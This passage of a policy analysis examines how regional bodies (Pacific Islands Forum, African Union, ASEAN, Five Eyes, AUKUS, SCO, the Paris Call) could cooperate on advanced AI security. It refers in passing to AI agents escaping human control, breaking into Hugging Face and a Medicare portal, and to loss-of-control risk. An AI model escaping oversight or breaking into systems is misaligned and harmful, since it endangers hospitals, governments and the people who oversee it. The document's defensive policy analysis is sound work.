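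The students are also more enthusiastic about informal diplomacy than their survey of Latin America supports. Four of the nine respondents there (44.4%) rated the effectiveness of such channels at two or lower on a five-point scale, although one interviewee found them useful for correcting regulatory details that officials had missed. The students acknowledge that willing interviewees may be unrepresentative, that many respondents skipped the open questions, and that they reached too few women. Their work is best read as a set of informed opinions and a source of questions for a larger survey.

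### The Pacific would have to share almost everything

In the Boe Declaration of 2018, leaders of the Pacific Islands Forum adopted a broad definition of security that covers human welfare, the environment, transnational crime and cyber security. They called climate change the greatest single threat to the region's people. The declaration does not mention AI, but its definition is broad enough to include an AI-assisted attack on a hospital. Getting officials to focus on this risk is difficult because the same few people may also be preparing for cyclones and rising seas.

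Some of these administrations are tiny. Tuvalu and Nauru each have about 10,000 people. In November 2022, attackers disabled the government networks of Vanuatu, a much larger state of over 300,000. Officials spent about a month working with private email accounts, pens and paper, and Australia sent help.

Staffing a duty desk around the clock is one example of why separate national teams make little sense. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and at least five once leave and illness are counted. The 14 self-governing island countries in the Forum would need 70 people to staff a desk each. One shared desk needs five, or ten if two people are always on duty. Each national government would then only have to provide someone the desk can reach at any hour.

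Pacific governments are used to this kind of arrangement. The Pacific Community, a regional scientific and technical organisation, and the World Health Organization set up a shared disease surveillance network for the islands in 1996. The Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network, which has connected government cyber officials since 2018 with Australian funding, could host the desk.

Australia and New Zealand could also use restricted models to test the islands' most important software, since both were on the partial list of countries with access to Mythos Preview. Some governments may not want Australian officers working in their systems. Solomon Islands, for instance, signed a security agreement with China in 2022. The desk's rules should therefore let each country decide who may enter its networks, and the Forum could pay for a few specialists who answer to all its members. If a storm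 or eruption cuts an undersea cable, remote help may be unavailable, so ministries also need local backups and printed instructions.

### Should advanced AI be a priority where other dangers are more pressing?

Many governments in these regions have good reason to put other dangers ahead of losing control of AI. A ministry in a country at war has to protect civilians from armed groups today. Segun and colleagues describe criminals in Ghana who use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams, and report that Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024. That figure overstates the damage because such counts include automated probes that fail, but ordinary fraud clearly costs people money every day. There is no public evidence that an escaped AI agent has caused serious harm in Africa, Latin America or the Pacific islands. It would be a mistake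 for a government to hire an expert on loss of control before it has anyone who can restore a hospital's records.

The same CERTs and health agencies deal with both existing threats and those from advanced AI. A CERT that can isolate an infected server, restore files and alert its counterparts in neighbouring countries will use the same skills against a criminal gang and against an AI agent that has escaped human control. A laboratory that identifies Ebola quickly will help whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate.

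Suppose that a health ministry has a 10% chance each year of a ransomware attack costing $10 million, so its expected loss is $1 million. If offline backups cost $300,000 a year and halve the damage, they save an expected $500,000. The ministry should buy them even if it thinks advanced AI is no danger at all. If AI makes attacks more frequent, the backups become a better bargain. (The figures are illustrative.)

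This argument applies to most of the early spending, but not to evaluations of models, agreements with developers or training in how to read an agent's records. These mainly serve AI risks, and they compete with ordinary work for skilled people. A busy CERT may also spend every day on fraud and never practise for a larger attack. It could set aside a little time for this, perhaps for two exercises a year and one officer to keep in touch with developers. Better-protected states have their own reason to help pay, as the earlier example of transfers between neighbours showed.

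Shared agencies also do little about some dangers. Hospital backups will not limit what an armed group's drones can do, and a CERT cannot rule on whether a recording of a politician is fake without becoming a party to the dispute.

### What Africa CDC did with limited means

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) is the closest African precedent for an AI body. The AU launched it in January 2017, after the West African Ebola epidemic. It began as a small office that relied partly on experts lent by partners. It used existing institutions in Egypt, Gabon, Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia for its five regional centres.

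This arrangement helped when COVID-19 appeared. At the start of February 2020, laboratories in only two African countries, Senegal and South Africa, could test for the virus. Africa CDC trained technicians from other countries together and distributed test kits, and within about three months more than 40 countries could test. It did this mostly by teaching people who already worked in national laboratories. An AI institute could do the same with staff from national CERTs, who would return home able to run a standard test and recognise the traces an AI agent leaves.

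Africa CDC was much less successful when it depended on foreign suppliers. African countries negotiated together for up to 400 million vaccine doses, but in March 2021 India restricted exports and much of the continent's expected supply stopped. Joint purchasing had got African governments a better contract, but they still didn't control a factory. A joint agreement for access to AI models would leave them in the same position if the United States suspended exports again. Africa CDC also still depends heavily on foreign donors, whose priorities can change.

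Its work on testing was also easier because Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, which let any competent laboratory develop a test without asking permission. An AI institute will often lack this advantage, because closed models, unlike open-weight ones, are not available in a similar way.

The AU could therefore begin with six people, placed with CERTs and universities that already have computers and students. On the same salary assumption, this would cost about $480,000 a year. In its first year the team could build a copy of one hospital records system that several countries use, attack it with open-weight models, and help the national CERTs fix the flaws it finds. Health ministries would get safer records even if no developer answered the team's letters.

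## Why do regional bodies act slowly, and do smaller groups do better?

The African Union's Peace and Security Council asked for a study of AI and security in June 2024 and was still waiting for it 22 months later. ASEAN's digital ministers took a year to choose a host city for their AI network. Such bodies are slow because in most of them a single member can block a decision, members that distrust one another withhold information, some members have far fewer experts than others, and governments face no penalty for breaking promises. In 2026 several governments tried to avoid these problems by cooperating in small groups outside the full regional bodies. These groups moved faster, but they required little of their members and left out many of the states most exposed to the risks.

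### How one objection stops everyone

Under a consensus rule, a proposal passes only if the member that likes it least accepts it. Suppose each of ASEAN's 11 members independently accepts a measure with probability 0.9. The chance that all accept is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. For five members it is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and for NATO's 32 it is 0.03. If ASEAN needed only nine members to agree, the chance would be 0.91. In this example, relaxing the consensus rule to nine of 11 members raises the chance of agreement more than shrinking the group to five.

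Real governments influence one another's decisions. Diplomats sound one another out before a meeting, and a state with no strong view often follows a neighbour or a patron. If seven of ASEAN's members always took the same position, only five separate decisions would remain, and the chance of agreement would rise from 0.31 to 0.59.

A determined opponent matters more than the number of members. Suppose ten governments each accept with probability 0.99 and the eleventh with probability 0.2. The chance that all eleven agree is 0.18. In a group of five that still includes the opponent, it is 0.19, so leaving out six willing members barely raises the chance of agreement. In July 2012 Cambodia, which held the ASEAN chair, would not accept wording on the South China Sea that other members wanted, so ASEAN's foreign ministers failed to issue a joint communiqué for the first time in 45 years.

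Such open failures are rare because negotiators usually soften a text until nobody objects. Some proposals are never negotiated, which is the reason a former head of NATO's cyber policy gave for expecting so little on AI at the Ankara summit.

Diplomats have found ways to reduce the delay. NATO often circulates a draft that takes effect at a deadline unless an ally objects in writing, so a busy or indifferent government cannot hold it up by doing nothing. ASEAN's charter lets willing members go ahead first with economic commitments, a formula known as "ASEAN minus X". But all members must agree to use the formula, and it does not cover security.

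### Rivals keep secrets, and experts are scarce

Before a government warns others about a flaw in its networks, it has to consider the least trustworthy recipient. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the warning (an illustrative figure), the chance of a leak is about 8% when the warning goes to the other four members of a five-state group, and 41% when it goes to the other 26 participants in the ASEAN Regional Forum. The sender can reduce the risk by removing details, but a neighbour often needs those details to find the intruder.

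States that want to exchange secrets first agree on who may read them and how to store them. Even Canada and France, allies since 1949, announced a new General Security of Information Agreement in June 2026 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). ASEAN members would have to negotiate 55 such agreements if every pair needed one. Intelligence services also usually forbid recipients to pass on information without the sender's consent. Australia may therefore be unable to share a US warning about an AI agent with Indonesia, even if the agent is heading for a server in Jakarta.

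Unequal technical capacity delays even governments that are willing to cooperate. An official who has no engineer to ask cannot judge whether a proposed test is sound, and may reasonably request more time or another study. Members with experts tend to ask for common tests or reporting rules, while those without ask for training and equipment first. The two sides can agree to do both, but then the rules wait until someone has found the money for the training.

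### What makes a government keep its promise?

ASEAN's charter refers serious breaches to the member states' leaders, who decide by consensus, so the accused government can block any penalty. The African Union has suspended several members after coups, but it has no comparable practice for governments that fail to report cyber incidents.

Some researchers think the lack of penalties matters less than it seems. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, a University of Cambridge study of regional AI policy, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) argue that many regions enforce rules by building members' capacity to comply, with neighbours sharing skills and helping one another. The researchers consider this more effective than punishment where governments have few means of carrying out a rule.

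This argument is convincing when a government wants to comply and can't. Fining a country whose CERT has only three employees would not help it hire more. But training does nothing to stop a government that gains from breaking its commitments, such as one that hides a breach by its own army's AI agent.

A region could instead make a benefit depend on compliance, for example by sharing its test results only with members that report their own incidents. This would need no court, but it would leave hospitals in the excluded country less protected, and their weakness could then harm the neighbours that imposed the rule.

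### How far AI advanced while ASEAN set up a network

The ASEAN AI Safety Network is a rough indication of how quickly regional bodies act. Its host city was announced 12 months after the network was approved in January 2025, and after 18 months ASEAN had still not formally established it. The table converts these periods into doublings of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate.

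| METR's doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Growth in 12 months | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 1.9 | 3.6 times | 2.8 | 7 times |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 2.8 | 7 times | 4.2 | 18 times |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 4.1 | 17 times | 6.2 | 71 times |

Even on the slowest trend, AI agents could handle tasks about seven times as long by the time ASEAN was preparing to launch its network. The figure of 71 is much less certain, since METR could not have measured growth that large with the tasks it was using. This rapid growth is a reason for officials not to tie a new body's mandate to what current systems can do. For example, a mandate to check chatbots for bias might have looked sensible in early 2025, but it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, whereas a mandate to pass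 on warnings about any AI system would have.

The comparison doesn't show that the danger to Southeast Asia grew sevenfold, because the time horizon is based on software tasks and harm doesn't rise in proportion to it. It also doesn't show that a faster network would have prevented any incident, since the network has no power over developers.

Slow decisions in ASEAN are poor evidence that the veto causes delay. Its digital ministers normally meet once a year and its leaders twice, so a proposal that just misses a meeting can wait for months even if no member objects. Majority voting does not guarantee speed either. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. A single government can move much faster. The United Kingdom announced an AI taskforce in April 2023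 and had turned it into a safety institute by November.

### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their intelligence partnership grew out of a 1946 agreement between the United Kingdom and the United States, so they settled long ago how to handle one another's secrets. On 22 June 2026, eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the heads of six of their cyber security agencies, including two from the United States, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The agencies expect frontier models to exceed industry's current expectations and to transform both attack and defence, and they write that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

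The agencies ask company boards and executives to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse their response to a breach. They also recommend using AI for defence. They admit that these actions "are not new" but argue that AI has made them urgent.

The advice is sound, and security managers can show the signatures to a reluctant board. But the agencies published no evidence for the timeline. They also did not commit to testing models together or warning other countries, and governments agree easily to a text that requires nothing new of them.

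The statement also came ten days after the US government had barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Cybersecurity Dive links that order to the same alarm about AI hacking. The order made no exception for the other four countries, although they had shared intelligence with the United States for eighty years. Their agencies were therefore urging companies to defend themselves with AI while some of the best models for the purpose were unavailable.

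Two months later, at the Five Country Ministerial (2026) in Sydney, the interior and security ministers of the five states committed to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models", but set no date or terms. They also compared lessons from their national AI exercises and discussed which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny. An agreed list would be valuable to other regions, but the ministers did not publish one.

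States outside the group can read and follow the June advice as easily as members can, but they lack the intelligence behind it. France objected to the American restrictions rather than to the warning. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that officials recognised the danger of frontier models but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). China has rejected earlier warnings from the group. When the Five Eyes accused Chinese state hackers of entering American infrastructure in 2023, China's foreign ministry dismissed the report as disinformation. The 2026 statement gives Beijing less to reject because it accuses no country.

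### AUKUS

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States founded AUKUS in 2021, mainly to equip Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. A second strand covers other military technology, including AI. In April 2023 the three countries jointly tested AI-enabled air and ground vehicles in England. They exchanged AI models between their drones and retrained the models during flight to recognise new targets. Later that year they announced common AI software for their P-8A patrol aircraft, which search for submarines with floating sensors called sonobuoys. The software lets each country process data from the others' sonobuoys.

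These are practical results, and a 55-member body could hardly have produced them. But AUKUS has concentrated on military uses of AI, and its published work does little to help civilian authorities identify dangerous commercial models. Australia and the United Kingdom arranged that separately, in an agreement announced on 25 May 2026 by the UK's technology department, DSIT (2026). The two countries' institutes agreed to share information on advanced AI capabilities and test models together. They will also exchange staff, according to MLex's *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership* (2026). The United States is not a party, and the agreement didn't prevent the Medicare portal breach the following month or speed up OpenAI's report of it.

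AUKUS leaves out Canada and New Zealand, the other two members of the Five Eyes, although both have explored joining its technology projects, as has Japan. France recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra in 2021 because it lost a large contract to the submarine deal. China accused the three AUKUS members of a Cold War mentality, while Indonesia and Malaysia worried about an arms race in their region. Most of these objections concerned submarines, but they still affect cooperation on AI, because a Southeast Asian government that distrusts AUKUS may hesitate to join a testing scheme run by the same three states.

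### Who attended Macron's meeting, and who signed?

Macron brought together a more varied group of about 50 participants, in Paris and online, on 9 November 2026. The meeting followed up a lunch between G7 leaders and AI executives at the June summit in Évian. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which relays a statement from the French presidency, the participants included Yoshua Bengio, the UN, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and executives of seven companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

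The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Fewer parties signed it than were on the guest list, according to the list of signatories that the Canadian prime minister's office published and NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) reproduces.

| Participant | At the meeting | On the published list of signatories |
| --- | --- | --- |
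| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Heads of state or government | Yes |
| Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom | Heads of state or government | No |
| United States | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | No |
| China | Not among the countries named | No |
| European Union | No official representative | No |

The ten companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society organisations also signed. Google and Meta did not (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*), although senior figures from both had attended the June lunch. Accounts differ on Japan. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists it among the first governments to endorse the text. The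 Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) noted the absence of an EU official, which is surprising given the EU's legal powers over developers.

Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The signatures support a narrower claim. The six governments, the companies and the other signatories agreed to:

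- build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, using the work of the international network of safety institutes, with special attention to cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control;
- publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format, in one public repository;
- improve early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

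Developers also promised to accept tests by qualified independent experts and to have a way to shut their systems down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

This is closer to what a neighbouring state needs than anything the Five Eyes or AUKUS has published, and the signatories include the developers behind the year's best-known agent incidents. The promise to report adds little for Finland, France and the Netherlands, since the EU's AI Act already obliges these developers to report serious incidents, but it could add more for Canada or Bahrain. The signatories have not said how soon a report is due or who should receive it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency specified no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who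 directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

Governments that had attended without signing responded politely and pointed to meetings of their own. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of the country's G20 presidency in 2027. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called international cooperation essential and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. According to Libnanews, she also thought states could monitor models in different ways.

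On 22 September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). A small group of states can go ahead despite a US objection, but it cannot give itself authority over companies under US jurisdiction.

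### A group centred on China and Russia

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) has no Western members, but rivalry among its members is still a problem. China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded it in 2001, and its ten members now include India, Pakistan, Iran and Belarus. At their 2025 summit in Tianjin, SCO leaders stressed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and President Xi Jinping proposed a joint centre for AI applications. The leaders focused much more on access and development, which many members want, than on testing dangerous models or warning about AI agents acting outside human control.

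The SCO has a binding agreement on information security from 2009, which could serve as a base for work on AI incidents. But its broad definition of threats includes information that harms another state's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural" environment. An AI agreement with the same definition could cover a chatbot that criticises a government as well as an agent that breaks into a power company. When SCO members took a similar code of conduct to the United Nations in 2011 and 2015, Western governments opposed it because they feared it would legitimise censorship.

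The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) does not include the United States or its treaty allies, but its ten member governments still have trouble agreeing because they too decide by consensus. In June 2025 India refused to sign a joint statement by the SCO's defence ministers because it did not mention an attack in Kashmir in which gunmen had killed 26 people, and the meeting ended without a statement. India and Pakistan are the members that would gain most from notifying each other of drone flights, but they are also the most likely to block each other's proposals.

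### Do different rules leave gaps between regions?

Each new group gives developers another set of definitions and contacts to deal with, and a country that belongs to none may receive no information. Sierra Leone attended the Paris meeting, but most African states did not attend and do not belong to the Five Eyes or the SCO.

A small group can admit other states later. In 2003 eleven states started the Proliferation Security Initiative to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, and more than 100 governments have since endorsed it. They could join one at a time because the founders gave no member a veto over the whole scheme. New signatories can join the Paris Call in the same way. But China has never joined the 2003 initiative, and an AI scheme that grew to 100 states without China or the United States would still lack most of the leading developers.

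Turobov, Coyle and Harding, researchers at Cambridge, think the fear of fragmentation is exaggerated. They analysed 327 policy documents from ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, and found different rules that serve similar purposes, which they call "functional equivalence". For example, ASEAN's voluntary standards and the EU's legal duties could both reduce bias in algorithms. If so, governments can cooperate without first adopting the same law.

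In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) extends the analysis to 1,041 documents spanning a decade, including some from NATO and the UN. He illustrates the finding with transparency. In their documents, APEC stresses that officials should authorise an AI system before its use, ASEAN asks that people be told when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. In his view, each approach lets people examine and contest a decision. He also sees an advantage in having many forums, because if a political quarrel blocks one, governments can still use another.

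His point about spare routes is persuasive for security. When the United States and China suspend bilateral talks, their officials may still meet at an ASEAN forum. The evidence of convergence is weaker than the number of documents suggests, for several reasons:

- A body that works by consensus publishes only what its members can all accept. Disagreements leave few traces in its documents, so a study of those documents will tend to find agreement.
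- The forums overlap. Seven ASEAN members belong to APEC, and the African Union has a seat in the G20.
- Forums also borrow from one another. Turobov argues that they reached similar priorities independently, but he also describes how the OECD's 2019 principles became a baseline that the G20 endorsed.
- A shared aim may have very different force behind it. He writes that ASEAN "mandates" disclosure, although ASEAN's guides on AI are voluntary.

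Governments also keep promises more readily when the promises are easy. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with a treaty because it requires little more than they would have done anyway, so a good record of compliance is little evidence of whether they would accept a more demanding treaty.

Agreement on general AI policy is therefore poor evidence about cooperation on security, where the rules of different regions have to work together. If Singapore reduces bias in hiring software through a voluntary standard and Germany does it by law, applicants in both countries benefit, and neither government depends on the other. But a warning about an AI agent has to pass from one country to the next. If one government requires a report within a day and its neighbour collects reports every quarter, a study of documents would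 count their rules as similar because both cover "incident reporting", yet the neighbour may learn of an attack three months late.

Governments could run a fairly cheap test of how well their arrangements fit together. They could send a report of the same fictional incident to the contacts of several groups on a Saturday night and record when a usable warning reached the CERT of a country that belongs to none of those groups.
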